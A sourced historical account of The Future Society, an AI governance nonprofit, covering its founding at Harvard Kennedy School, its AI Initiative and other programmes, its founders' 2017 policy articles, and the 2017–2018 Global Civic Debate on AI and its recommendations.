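# The Future Society's founding at Harvard Kennedy School and its early years, 2014–2018

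## A student group at Harvard Kennedy School, 2014–2015

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit organisation that works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Graduate students at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's school of public policy, started it in 2014 as "The Future Society at Harvard Kennedy School". It now works in the United States and Europe. Its mission is to "align artificial intelligence through better governance", according to Idealist's *The Future Society*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site. TFS took in $20,100 in 2016, the first year for which it filed a tax return, and $3.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, an entry in a database of American nonprofit tax returns.

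TFS's beginnings matter to the history of AI governance mostly because of who started it and how early. It came from a school that trains public officials, whereas two better-known AI projects of 2014 came from scientists and technologists. Its first president, Nicolas Miailhe, recounts in AI Commons' *Nicolas Miailhe* that he went on to join expert groups on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Most of the evidence on the first two years comes from short biographies of the founders, of the kind people usually write themselves.

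TFS is separate from two older organisations with similar names. One was a Harvard undergraduate club, also called the Future Society, which a freshman set up in 2010 to discuss transhumanism and the distant future. Eight students attended its first meeting of the 2012 school year, according to Marshall's *Future Society Meets To Discuss Human Existence*. The other is the World Future Society, a membership organisation that dates from 1966, according to On Think Tanks' *World Future Society*.

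### The setting

Harvard Kennedy School opened in the 1930s as the Harvard Graduate School of Public Administration. It trains people for public leadership, does research and works directly with policymakers. A student group there could expect to reach future civil servants and to find faculty who knew how governments make decisions, but not necessarily many people who built AI systems.

TFS calls itself a "think-and-do tank". Like other think tanks, a think-and-do tank publishes research in the hope that officials will read it, but it also runs its own projects, events and training, and may sell advice. *The Future Society*, by the accounting and consulting firm EY, lists policy research, consulting, seminars and summits, educational programmes and special projects among the organisation's activities.

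"AI governance" covers the laws, standards, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use AI. It includes "hard" governance, such as binding law and treaties, and "soft" governance, such as standards and codes of conduct. TFS uses the term in this wide sense. On Idealist, it lists corporate policies and global principles alongside legislation, so a company's internal rule on facial recognition would also count as governance.

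Few organisations worked on AI policy in 2014. The University of Oxford had housed the Future of Humanity Institute since 2005. The Future of Life Institute began in March 2014, with founders including the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It held its opening event, a panel on the benefits and risks of technology, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the same city as the Kennedy School. Its main concern was that general AI, meaning a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, might endanger humanity. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence followed in December, with a plan to assess the field about every five years for at least a century. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, trace the study to a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research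 had commissioned in 2008 as president of the field's oldest scientific society. The organisers had expected to prepare for several years, but within a few months they found that AI was entering daily life and drawing public attention too quickly for that, so they shortened the schedule. The first report, published in September 2016, dealt with narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks; Grosz and Stone still classed general AI as science fiction in 2018. The report called for much broader and deeper understanding of AI at every level of government, a need that a group at a school of government was well placed to notice.

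### The founders

Before he came to the Kennedy School, Miailhe was regional director for South Asia at Safran Sagem, a French aerospace, defence and security manufacturer. He already held a master's degree in geostrategy and industrial dynamics from Panthéon-Assas University in Paris, and at Harvard he took a Master in Public Administration. Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Nicolas Miailhe* lists ten years of professional experience in emerging markets such as India. MBRSG's *Nicolas Miailhe*, a biography from a school of government in Dubai, gives more than fifteen years in high technology before Harvard. The lower figure is probably more accurate for 2014, since the biographies from his time as a Harvard fellow agree on about ten years, and the higher one may include some years after he arrived.

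He had also started organisations before. In 2009 he set up Sisyphos, a nonprofit network that linked people in India and Europe who wanted to understand "NBIC" technologies (the converging fields of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science). People for Global Transformation, a group of fifteen prominent figures from different countries, followed in 2012. Accounts of its purpose vary. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society describes it as a think-and-do tank that advised city officials on urban development, and says Miailhe co-convened it. Tufts Institute for Global Leadership's *Nicolas Miailhe, Senior Visiting Research Fellow at Harvard Kennedy School* names him as its convener and describes its aim as shaping the century's debate on global development and governance, with technology at the centre. Either way, Miailhe had already tried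 out both the label "think-and-do tank" and the practice of gathering people from several professions around the effects of new technology before TFS.

Hugo Zylberberg, who was interested in the internet as a political space, held a Master of Science from the École polytechnique, the French engineering school, and took a Master in Public Policy at the Kennedy School. His author page on Lawfare, a national security law site, lists him as a co-founder of TFS and mentions earlier work in business development for an open source software company. He later coordinated programmes on cybersecurity, internet governance and the digital economy at Columbia University.

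Simon Mueller's background was in management consulting. InformIT's *Simon Mueller*, a page on the technology publisher's site, describes him as a project leader at Boston Consulting Group with clients in robotics and 3D printing, and a former general manager of the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank. The page also lists him as a co-founder of TFS but doesn't mention Harvard, so it supports his part in the founding without showing that he was a student there. ProPublica's list of TFS officers, which starts with the 2019 return, names him as unpaid treasurer, clerk and director, and he was still treasurer in 2024.

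The evidence for a fourth founder, Ionut Lacusta, is much weaker. Longterm Wiki's *The Future Society* (2026), an online database entry, lists four founders by code instead of name and dates the student club to the autumn of 2014. An automated check on the site in April 2026 rated the founder record "unverifiable" because its source named only Miailhe. The tax returns don't list Lacusta as an officer, but this proves little, since they don't list Zylberberg either and student co-founders often move on when they graduate. Lacusta may well have been there at the start, but the claim needs a better source than an aggregator. Longterm Wiki also describes the founders as students of public administration, which is slightly wrong because Zylberberg's degree was in public policy.

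Miailhe's biographies differ on whether he "founded" or "co-founded" the group. On AI Commons, he writes that he founded it. OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*, a speaker's page for an event, says he "co-founded" TFS in the text but calls him "Founder & President" in the heading. "Co-founded" is more accurate, because Zylberberg's and Mueller's biographies also credit them as co-founders. "Founded" probably reflects his long presidency. The Tufts biography, one of the earlier ones, calls him a co-founder who had "taken a leadership role" since 2014.

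### A mission wider than AI

AI was one subject among several at first. Zylberberg's page at Lawfare gives the group's aim as raising awareness of "the technologies that fundamentally transform the way we live" and doesn't mention AI. Miailhe's Harvard and Tufts biographies describe his field as cities, civic life and "emerging technosciences", areas such as biotechnology in which research and engineering are hard to separate. The Harvard biography says he worked on governance "of, and through," these technologies. He was interested both in how governments might regulate them and in how governments might use them to involve citizens. The interest in involving citizens returned in 2017, when TFS held an online public debate on the governance of AI.

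TFS began to narrow its focus in 2015, when Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes co-founded the AI Initiative within it. A speakers' agency's profile, *Nicolas Miailhe*, describes TFS partway through this change, as specialising in the governance of emerging technologies, "starting with" artificial intelligence. Mueller's biography goes further, describing TFS as developing "governance solutions" for intelligent and autonomous systems. A student club can raise awareness with a room and a list of speakers, but developing solutions takes staff, money and somebody in government willing to listen.

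These descriptions are later accounts, not a charter from 2014. The Tufts biography mentions the AI Initiative, so it dates from 2015 at the earliest, and Zylberberg had already graduated when Lawfare published his. The case that the original mission was broad is reasonable, and it rests on the similar terms in which two founders described their interests and on the later profile, which treats AI as a starting point. However, people can remember a club's purpose as neater than it was.

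The same sources give no dated events for 2014 or 2015, attendance figures or lists of speakers. The best guide to what the group did may be the later nonprofit's mission, which Charity Navigator's *Future Society Inc* reproduces. It says the nonprofit "organizes and hosts panels, talks, workshops and debates", produces research and takes part in conferences. One would expect much the same of a discussion group at a policy school, and the mission mentions no specific technology. Miailhe also spoke outside Harvard. The Tufts page accompanies a talk he gave to a class there, in or after 2015, on "Governing Emerging Technosciences".

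### What "incubated at Harvard" meant

TFS was a student group that carried the Kennedy School's name, and its leader stayed on at the school as a fellow. Miailhe writes that he "originally incubated" TFS there, which suggests a closer tie than the documented one, since business incubators choose young companies and give them office space, advice and sometimes money. InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*, a profile from a site that tracks advocacy groups, confusingly states that TFS itself began "as an incubator".

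At Harvard Kennedy School, Miailhe was a research fellow at the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, one of the school's research centres, and then a senior visiting research fellow in the school's Program on Science, Technology and Society, which studies how science and technology bear on politics and social life. These fellowships gave him a Harvard title and colleagues to talk to while TFS was getting established, but they were personal appointments and did not make TFS a research centre of the university.

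It is unclear whether the school also gave the group money or office space. Miailhe's biographies mention neither. TFS filed no tax returns for its years as a student group, and its returns for 2016 and 2017 list all income as "contributions", which could include gifts from Harvard. The evidence supports, at most, that the school lent the group a name and a setting.

The separate American nonprofit, Future Society Inc, dates from 2016. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, gives that year of formation from tax records, and ProPublica's series of the nonprofit's tax returns starts in the same year. The corporation received $20,100 in its first year and spent nothing, which suggests that it existed mainly on paper. According to InfluenceWatch, it obtained tax exemption on 1 May 2017 under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charitable and educational organizations whose donors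 can deduct their gifts.

ProPublica's figures for the first three years show how modest the operation was:

| Year | Contributions | Fees for services | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $20,100 | $0 | $0 | $20,100 |
| 2017 | $53,827 | $0 | $44,582 | $29,345 |
| 2018 | $96,400 | $70,615 | $231,749 | $30,427 |

InfluenceWatch lists zero revenue for all three years. That must be an error, since its own table shows the organisation holding $20,100 in assets at the end of 2016. In the last row above, TFS spent about $65,000 more than it took in during 2018, yet its net assets rose slightly. Either the full return includes an adjustment that the summary omits, or one of the numbers is wrong.

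TFS seems to have dropped Harvard from its name gradually. Miailhe's Tufts biography calls it "The Future Society at Harvard Kennedy School", and his page at the Program on Science, Technology and Society calls it "The Future Society at HKS". By November 2016, The Harvard Crimson (2016), the university's student newspaper, was calling it just "the Future Society" in a report on an AI panel at the Kennedy School's John F. Kennedy Jr. Forum. The report identified Miailhe as a senior fellow at the school. The newspaper may have shortened the name, so the article doesn't establish when the name changed, but it is consistent with the corporation's registration that year without Harvard in its name.

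The student group probably continued for a while alongside the new nonprofit after incorporation. In October 2017, five months after the tax exemption, The Harvard Crimson's *Will You Still Have a Job When the Robots Arrive?* (2017) still described the AI Initiative as a Kennedy School student organisation. The reporter may have used an old label, but the article also mentions the group's members and a panel on automation and jobs that it had hosted that autumn.

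## The AI Initiative and the turn to artificial intelligence, 2015–2017

Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes set up the AI Initiative within TFS in 2015, probably around the middle of the year. *Mapping the future*, a January 2017 interview with both men on the Centre for Public Impact's website, puts the launch eighteen months earlier.

Hodes had much the same education as Miailhe. *Cyrus Hodes*, a profile from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, lists a master's degree in defence, geostrategy and industrial dynamics from Paris II (Panthéon-Assas) and a Master in Public Administration from the Kennedy School. However, he had more direct experience of building machines. According to the author notes in Miailhe and Hodes's 2017 article *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he was running a biotechnology venture and a robotics start-up that worked on self-guided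 vehicles, and was vice-president and director for AI at TFS.

The AI Initiative brought together Harvard students, researchers, alumni and faculty with outside experts. Miailhe told the Centre for Public Impact that most governments, especially in the West, had begun to study AI but had no way to coordinate with one another. The initiative's programme therefore included forums at Harvard, a global conference on AI and defence, and a yearly summit. The initiative would also work towards a global agreement on safeguards, transparency standards and design guidelines, and then help officials and companies apply the agreed rules. This was an ambitious programme for a group whose new corporation spent nothing in 2016. The interview presents these plans as priorities and gives no dates or attendance for the conference or the summit, so it is unclear whether either had taken place by then.

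The initiative had some access to policymakers. Hodes said in the same interview that it was working with the OECD to assess how fast AI was advancing and what this meant for economies and public policy. His Foresight Institute profile also lists the French Parliament and a Japanese ministry, without dates.

### CitX and Science, Law and Society

TFS added two more programmes in 2016, CitX and the Science, Law and Society Initiative. *Harnessing Promise and Mitigating Risk with Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Alumni Entrepreneurs podcast page, gives the year and names Miailhe as a co-founder of both. Slides that The Future Society presented in February 2018 list the two as equals of the AI Initiative, so AI was still formally one of three programmes.

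The slides and the podcast page mention CitX but don't describe its work. It probably dealt with how residents and city governments use technology, but this is a guess based on its name, which suggests citizens or cities, and on Miailhe's page at the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, which lists "urban innovation and civic technologies" among his specialities. CitX may have been a small project, or little more than a plan.

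Science, Law and Society is better documented because it had a prominent chair, Nicolas Economou. He ran H5, a company that uses software to search large collections of documents for evidence in lawsuits, a task known as electronic discovery. In the podcast episode *AI and the Law with Nicolas Economou*, Vaziri (2018) introduces him as the programme's co-founder and chair and as a senior adviser to the AI Initiative. Lawyers had to decide early on whether to trust software to identify relevant documents, since a missed document can change the outcome of a case. Economou had argued for scientific methods in electronic discovery, and the programme extended this interest to law and technology more widely. He was still leading the programme after 2019, according to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's later speaker profile, *Nicolas Economou*.

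### The IEEE ethics initiative

Hodes, Miailhe and Economou all joined the Global Initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards. The initiative set up committees to develop ethical principles for AI and autonomous systems. Hodes sat on the committees for policy, well-being and general principles, according to the Foresight Institute, and his author note in the 2017 article lists him as a member. Economou was co-chairing the law committee by May 2018. Miailhe's note in the 2017 article doesn't mention the IEEE, so he may have joined later than Hodes. His speaker's page at the OECD, a later biography, lists him on three committees but doesn't name them.

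The IEEE gave TFS a place among engineers that a group from a school of government would not otherwise have had. Hodes told the Centre for Public Impact that there was a "disconnect" between technologists and policymakers, because people who build AI tend to worry that regulation will impede their work. An engineering association's ethical principles are a form of soft governance, and engineers are more likely to accept them from their own profession than from a ministry. The biographies are better evidence of contacts than of influence, because they don't record what any of the three men contributed to the committees' documents.

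According to the Tufts Institute for Global Leadership, Miailhe was also a fellow of the Institute for Data Driven Design, which was affiliated with the MIT Media Lab.

### The forum of November 2016

The best-documented event of these years is the panel on AI at the Kennedy School's John F. Kennedy Jr. Forum in November 2016. TFS organised it with the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the school's research centre on security and science policy. Juliette Kayyem, a national security expert who lectured at the school, introduced the subject. The Harvard Crimson reported what each speaker said:

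- Edward Felten, deputy chief technology officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, discussed a recent White House report on the difficulties of bringing AI into government.
- David Kenny, general manager of IBM Watson, the computer company's AI business, spoke about commercial uses. He expected AI to take over simpler jobs and free people for more advanced ones.
- Rosalind Picard, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, described machines that recognise their surroundings and behave accordingly. She expected AI to measure emotion in a classroom and work out which state is best for learning.
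- Miailhe spoke about TFS.

For an organisation two years old, this was an impressive panel. The partnership with the Belfer Center probably helped, as did the Forum's standing.

Miailhe said that TFS's mission was to "question technology and innovation and how to govern them, not regulate them". He also spoke of managing technologies and of using the Kennedy School to convene the rest of the university. Regulation usually means binding rules made and enforced by a public authority, whereas governance also includes softer means, such as discussions in which people decide what they want from a technology. On this reading, Miailhe saw TFS's job as getting the right people to talk to one another before any law was made.

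The distinction is blurry because TFS itself counts legislation as governance. Two months after saying "Not regulate them", Miailhe told the Centre for Public Impact that how governments regulate the flow of data would be essential to AI's future. The AI Initiative's own programme also included helping officials implement "rules and regulations", so it would be a mistake to read his remark as opposition to AI law. He did worry about getting the balance wrong, because Europe's strict privacy protections could hold back companies that train algorithms on personal data, while the United States and China had weaker rules. He made the remark on a panel, and it was reported in a student newspaper. It probably reflected the audience as much as a settled doctrine, since an IBM executive was on the stage and TFS wanted companies to keep coming.

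The two founders also adjusted their message to whoever held office. The administration Felten worked for was about to leave office, and in January 2017 Hodes suggested that stressing national security might work better if the aim was to have President Trump build on its AI work.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

In 2017 Miailhe and Hodes set out their ideas at length in the journal of the Veolia Institute, which belongs to the French water, waste and energy company Veolia. They began by noting that intelligence has no universally accepted definition, so definitions of AI vary too. Most describe programs that can learn, adapt and act successfully in changing and uncertain surroundings.

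The article then attributes the timing of AI's rise to three converging trends. People and connected machines were producing enormous amounts of data. Cloud computing let organisations rent as much computing power as they needed over the internet instead of buying supercomputers. Machine learning, an old branch of computer science in which algorithms find patterns in data, could now use both. The algorithms needed large numbers of examples to learn from, and few organisations could previously have afforded the computing power to process them.

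This is an account of causes more than a definition, but it was useful for policy because it explained "AI" in terms of things governments already dealt with, such as data. Miailhe and Hodes argued that the size of a company's databases had come to matter more than its code, and cited Facebook, which improved its image recognition with the nearly ten billion pictures that users published every day. They concluded that about a dozen American and Chinese companies were on course to control AI. If that is right, privacy law and competition law are also AI policy.

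The authors also distinguish AI, which supplies an autonomous machine's cognitive functions, from robotics, which supplies its motor functions. They expected slower progress on machines that had to make more complex movements. Machines could already beat people at some image recognition in radiology but were still poor at walking and handling objects, which most animals do easily. Some highly trained office workers might therefore face automation before some manual workers do.

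The article describes narrow AI as working strictly within the scenarios for which people programmed it. Its examples are IBM Watson and AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016. General AI would have to apply what it learned in one field to another, which the authors thought had happened "only very embryonically". They compare a child, who needs five to ten pictures to recognise an elephant, with a neural network, which needs more than a million.

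They report that some experts expected general AI in ten years, some in thirty, some in a hundred or more, and some never. They quote a 2015 review by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. In seven surveys, the median dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI fell in the 2020s, and those for a 50% chance fell between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts warned that several of the surveys probably included too many optimists.

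In a companion article on the benefits, *Economic, Social and Public Policy Opportunities Enabled by Automation*, Miailhe borrows from three economists the idea of AI as a "prediction technology". When prediction costs less, people use more of it: insurers to price risks, factories to repair machines before they break, hospitals to catch illness early. One example is a Google data centre where DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used machine learning to reduce the energy needed for cooling. Miailhe reports a 15% cut in total power use, but DeepMind's figure covered only the overhead, the energy used beyond the computing equipment. Another example is a study of breast cancer diagnosis in which the algorithm alone had an error rate of 7.5%, pathologists alone 3.5%, and the two together 0.5%. Miailhe relies on consulting firms for estimates covering whole economies. Accenture claimed that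 AI could double growth rates in twelve developed countries by 2035, and the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that automation could add 0.8 to 1.4% a year to global productivity. Both firms advise companies on automation, so their figures deserve more caution than the breast cancer study.

### Reforms for an automated economy

In *The Policy Challenges of Automation*, Miailhe turns to the drawbacks of automation, above all its effect on jobs. Estimates of how many jobs could be automated differed widely. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne found in 2013 that about 47% of American jobs were susceptible to automation within two decades, while a 2016 OECD study put the figure at 9% across 21 countries. Much of the gap arises because Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while the OECD looked at the separate tasks within each job, and many jobs that seem easy to automate include some tasks that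 aren't. (The article gives the 9% as a share of tasks, but its footnote treats the country figures as shares of jobs, which is what the OECD study measured.) McKinsey's estimate that about half of paid activities could be automated, but fewer than 5% of occupations entirely, shows how both findings can hold.

Miailhe didn't choose among these numbers. He argued that the outcome depended on policy. He said reforms should cover the whole economy at first, because nobody could yet separate the effects of AI from those of trade, weak unions or earlier policies.

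The boldest social security option was a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Miailhe reported that supporters thought it simpler and fairer than existing welfare, while opponents thought it would discourage work and might even increase inequality. He didn't take a side, and looked to an experiment in Finland for evidence. That trial paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people for two years, so it could test whether a guaranteed payment discourages job-seeking but not what happens when everybody receives one. He also gave more moderate options, such as extending unemployment insurance to people who leave a job to retrain or start a business, and wanted workers to keep their health and retirement benefits when they change jobs. Keeping benefits between jobs is perhaps the most practical suggestion in the article, because it would help people who change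 jobs for any reason, even if AI destroyed few jobs.

Miailhe expected automation to shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and he favoured progressive taxes to correct this. He opposed a narrow tax on robots, which Bill Gates had recently supported, because he thought it could slow growth and invite lawsuits. A robot tax also needs a legal definition of a robot, which would be awkward when much automation is software. The article doesn't specify tax rates or which forms of capital to tax.

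The White House had estimated that automated vehicles threatened 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, including those of 1.3 to 1.7 million heavy truck drivers. Miailhe noted that the United States spent 0.1% of its national income on job training and similar programmes in 2014, against an average of 0.6% in other OECD countries. He cited a White House calculation that raising federal training funds from $3 billion to $18 billion a year would retrain another 2.5 million people at $6,000 each. He wanted governments to fund such programmes by taxing capital, and to judge them by whether people found work and what they earned. He also called for research into which tasks were at risk and which new jobs were appearing. The weakness of this approach is that a government can pay for a course without knowing which skills will still be in demand when it ends, as Miailhe conceded in calling for research.

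**Education.** Miailhe argued that schools should secure basic literacy and mathematics, since people with few skills were the most exposed, and offer apprenticeships as an alternative to academic study. He wanted computational thinking, creativity and emotional intelligence in the curriculum. Software would deliver more of the content, and teachers would become coaches and mentors. He also asked for civic education about data and AI and how societies might govern them. Later in 2017, TFS attempted this kind of civic education itself with an online public debate.

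According to the abstract, regulatory frameworks need "rebalancing" to prevent discrimination by algorithms and abuses of privacy, and to ensure control and accountability. The article itself does not discuss this, and it proposes no law, agency or test for AI systems. Its reforms deal almost entirely with what happens to people after companies have adopted the technology. They were relevant to ministries of labour, finance and education, but would not have helped an official decide whether a particular system was safe to use.

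### Setting general AI aside

In *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miailhe and Hodes describe general AI and superintelligence, then exclude both from the rest of their analysis. They use "AI" to mean machine-learning algorithms that, together with sensors and other programs, sense, comprehend and act on the world. They present this as a practical choice to narrow the definition, but the preceding pages give other reasons for it. Experts disagreed about whether general AI would ever arrive. Its benchmark, human intelligence, was poorly understood, and a government that waited for machines to reach it might overlook serious harm from narrow systems in the meantime.

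That last argument is a good one, because a credit-scoring program can discriminate without having general intelligence, and a truck driver can lose a job to a machine that can only drive. The choice also gave TFS something definite to offer officials, who could act on retraining budgets and pension rules within a term of office. The White House and the OECD were already publishing on the same questions. As a young organisation, TFS would have risked losing many of those readers if it had opened with superintelligence in 2017.

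But the authors' own figures make the exclusion harder to defend. They write that general AI would amplify the consequences of narrow AI at least tenfold. If so, even a 10% chance of general AI would matter as much, on average, as all the effects of narrow AI together, and the surveys they quote put the date for a 10% chance in the 2020s. They also accept that superintelligence could have "existential consequences" for humanity. A short article didn't have to cover the subject, and they did recommend more research and a moderate public debate on it. But the exclusion left out what governments should do if developers built far more capable systems sooner than expected: who should test them before release, who could stop an unsafe one, and how rival countries might agree on limits. The agreement on safeguards that the AI Initiative hoped for could have covered these questions, but the 2017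 articles didn't develop the idea.

The line between narrow and general AI has since blurred. In late 2026 a single model can write software, prove theorems and analyse images, which doesn't fit the article's description of narrow AI well. Miailhe and Hodes expected such versatility to come in the following decades from a convergence of machine learning and neuroscience. Most of it came sooner, from much larger amounts of data and computing power, two factors they had used to explain AI's rise. They were right that a few companies would dominate, but their list of ten omits OpenAI, which already existed, and Anthropic, which had not yet been founded. Miailhe left as chief executive of TFS in December 2023 and now runs PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that works on the evaluation and alignment of the most advanced models, according to his Foresight Institute profile.

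## The Global Civic Debate on AI, 2017–2018

While Miailhe and Hodes were publishing their own views on AI, TFS consulted the public on how to govern it. The consultation, called the Global Civic Debate, ran on a website and at events from 7 September 2017 to 31 March 2018. About 2,200 people took part. TFS then spent six months turning their contributions into seven "key insights" and four groups of recommendations for policymakers. The project was large for an organisation with such a small budget, and TFS's partners probably paid part of the cost.

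### How the debate worked

The debate opened with the first of three webinars. The speakers were Hodes, Kay Firth-Butterfield of the IEEE's ethics initiative, and Frank Escoubes, head of Bluenove, the French consulting company that supplied the online platform. The organisers planned a six-month campaign that would give governments "actionable policy tools", according to *Part 1* (2017), a notice from the IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society. The campaign lasted almost seven months.

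Bluenove developed the platform, Assembl, in partnership with MIT under a European research programme called CATALYST, according to the A&NMT Chair at Aix-Marseille University. Long discussions in ordinary web forums tend to drift. Assembl instead moves participants through four phases, which Escoubes, Miailhe and Jain (2017) call sense-making, ideation, exploration and prioritisation in *The Role of (augmented) Collective Intelligence for Municipal Governance*. Participants first answer open questions, and can read and vote on one another's answers. They then discuss particular issues at length in a forum. Next, the platform presents an issue as a choice between two opposed positions, to sharpen the disagreement. Finally, participants spend voting tokens on the proposals they prefer, and the proposals with the most tokens become the final ones.

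Staff guide the discussion throughout. Facilitators recruit and encourage participants, knowledge managers check facts, harvesters pick out and sort the main ideas, and synthesizers write regular summaries and a final overview. According to Bluenove's own description, *Massive collective intelligence platform*, an algorithm sorts messages first, but people make the final decisions. Harvesters and synthesizers have considerable power because an idea they overlook is unlikely to reach the final report.

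Miailhe and his colleague Arohi Jain interviewed Escoubes for an article that came out in December 2017, midway through the debate. Escoubes described Assembl in general terms and didn't mention TFS's consultation. An Assembl consultation usually takes six to ten weeks, but TFS's took about thirty, so TFS must have adapted the timetable and may have changed the phases too.

Two of the discussion themes appear in Foresight For Development's *Governing the rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on an African website about long-term planning. "Re-inventing Man & Machine Relationship" was about whether people's growing bond with their devices could give them more power over their lives. "Rights, Ethics & Bias" covered how to build ethical principles into "black-boxed" machines, whose workings people cannot inspect, and how to stop algorithms from amplifying biases in human data. Another theme,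 "Imaginaries of AI", was about how people picture the technology.

TFS also held 21 online and offline events and sent 21 newsletters. Escoubes had told his interviewers that online consultations exclude some people and therefore need to be combined with workshops and meetings. Bluenove's workshops include "BrightMirror" sessions, where participants use fiction to imagine the future. Staff add the ideas from such meetings to the platform.

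### The partners

In The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the executive summary of the results, TFS lists 17 partners:

| Kind of body | Partners |
|---|---|
| Companies and a corporate research institute | H5, Bluenove, Tencent Research Institute (China) |
| Professional and scientific societies | IEEE, the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence |
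| French public bodies | CNIL (the data protection authority), CNNum (a digital advisory council) |
| French press | *Les Echos* (a business newspaper), *Usbek & Rica* (a magazine about the future) |
| Innovation bodies | Cap Digital (a French business cluster), Nesta (a British foundation) |
| Futures organisations | World Future Society, The Millennium Project |
| Research and advocacy on AI and existential risk | Future of Life Institute, and two Cambridge centres: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) |
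| Security policy | Geneva Centre for Security Policy |

The list is impressive for a three-year-old organisation, although six of the 17 were French and most of the others were American or British. None was based in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Russia, although the platform had a Russian version. H5's head, Nicolas Economou, chaired one of TFS's own programmes, so H5 was not an outside supporter.

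TFS doesn't specify what each partner contributed. Bluenove supplied the platform and the IEEE publicised the opening. Some of the others may have done little more than lend their logo and send a message to a mailing list.

### How many people took part, and how much

TFS reports more than 3,300 contributions, which matches the total of 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes (3,365). About 62% of the contributions were therefore votes, which take a few seconds each.

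| Measure | Total | Average per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 70,390 | 32 |
| Learning hours | 2,525 | 1.1 |
| Votes | 2,074 | 0.9 |
| Written proposals | 1,291 | 0.6 |

The 702 people who wrote anything made up 32% of the participants and averaged fewer than two proposals each. That share is respectable for an online forum, where most people usually just read. Proposals averaged about 1.6 votes each, too few to rank most of them with any confidence, and TFS doesn't report how the votes were distributed. It also doesn't define "learning hours". If the term means time spent on the platform, the average participant spent a little over an hour there in seven months.

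TFS also claims to have "reached" over 5.5 million people on social media, but such figures usually count everyone who might have seen a post. The debate was small by the standard of Escoubes, who spoke of collective intelligence as needing tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

### The seven insights

TFS released the report on 26 September 2018 at the European Parliament in Brussels, together with Marietje Schaake, a member of the parliament. In its invitation to the European AI Alliance, an online forum on AI policy, The Future Society described the participants as a mixture of experts, practitioners, policymakers and citizens. The insights were, in brief:

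1. The popular notion of AI is obsolete, because the public still remembers the conscious machines of films. Policymakers should think instead of complex systems of people and technology that depend on big data, machine learning and supercomputing.
2. Societies expect different things from AI, but all of them want to be able to trust it. Technical standards, certification and better explanations of how systems reach decisions would help.
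3. Blockchain, a shared digital record that many computers hold and no single party can easily alter, might protect personal data and encourage people to share it.
4. AI could bring a leap in social progress, for example on poverty and climate change, if societies put checks in place.
5. Governance must keep adapting, and must stop companies and countries from lowering their ethical standards to get ahead of one another.
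6. People's fears of losing safety and control deserve serious attention, especially where humans leave the chain of command.
7. As machines approach general intelligence or superintelligence, people will have to reconsider their own place in the world.

Hannah Bergstrom gave some of the detail behind these headings in an October 2018 article for Diplomatic Courier, a global affairs magazine. One suggestion for building trust was a global ethics committee to act as a "watchdog" over companies. To keep people in control, doctors could use an AI system's findings but reach their own diagnoses, and courts could use AI to speed up investigations but leave legal decisions to humans. Participants also imagined life without a normal working week and wondered whether people would flourish or become idle.

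The point about the obsolete notion of AI probably didn't originate with the participants. Miailhe and Hodes had explained AI in terms of the same three ingredients in their 2017 article, and Miailhe also used them in undated slides for SCOR, a French reinsurance company. The participants may well have agreed with him, but TFS reported as a finding a definition that its leaders had published before the debate ended.

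Calling trust "a universal desire" in the heading is also an overstatement. Beneath it, TFS writes only that trust is valuable "to the debate community". People who spend an evening discussing AI governance probably care more than most about trust in AI.

The last two points on the list are more surprising, because Miailhe and Hodes had set general AI aside in 2017 as a distraction from nearer problems. The members of the public who took part wanted to talk about it, and the partners who studied existential risk presumably did too.

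### The recommendations

#### Better decisions by governments

TFS wanted governments to build up "decision intelligence", the study of how actions lead to outcomes. Officials would find the right mix of specialists for a problem, check whether a policy had the intended effect and adjust it. Few people would object to this, but it is too general to help an official much. The proposals under this heading were more concrete.

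One proposal was an Intergovernmental Panel on AI (IPAI), modelled on the United Nations climate panel, in which a large group of AI scientists and other experts would regularly assess the technology so that governments could start from the same facts. Another was an AI4SDGs Center, where businesses, governments, universities and civil society would apply AI to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as those on poverty and health. The centre would use AI to monitor and predict progress towards the goals, and test the panel's "policy recommendations" in real projects. The climate panel, however, reviews evidence and avoids telling governments what to do, which helps countries with opposed policies to accept its reports. An AI panel that recommended policies might lose that advantage.

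TFS also called for a move from "United States versus China" to "United States with China", in which the two countries would narrow the differences in their business models, technical standards and general outlook on AI. It proposed no treaty or standing forum for this. TFS was already working on US–China cooperation three months before it published this recommendation from the debate. In June 2018, it convened a meeting of American and Chinese technology leaders at Half Moon Bay, California, as Economou, Miailhe and Hodes recount in *The Future Is Cognitive*.

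#### Rules across borders

The second group ranges from soft to hard governance. TFS favoured international technical standards, and wanted established organisations to write ethical guidelines and codes of conduct that would be universal but adaptable to different cultures. It did not specify which principles should be universal, although most disputes would probably be about this choice.

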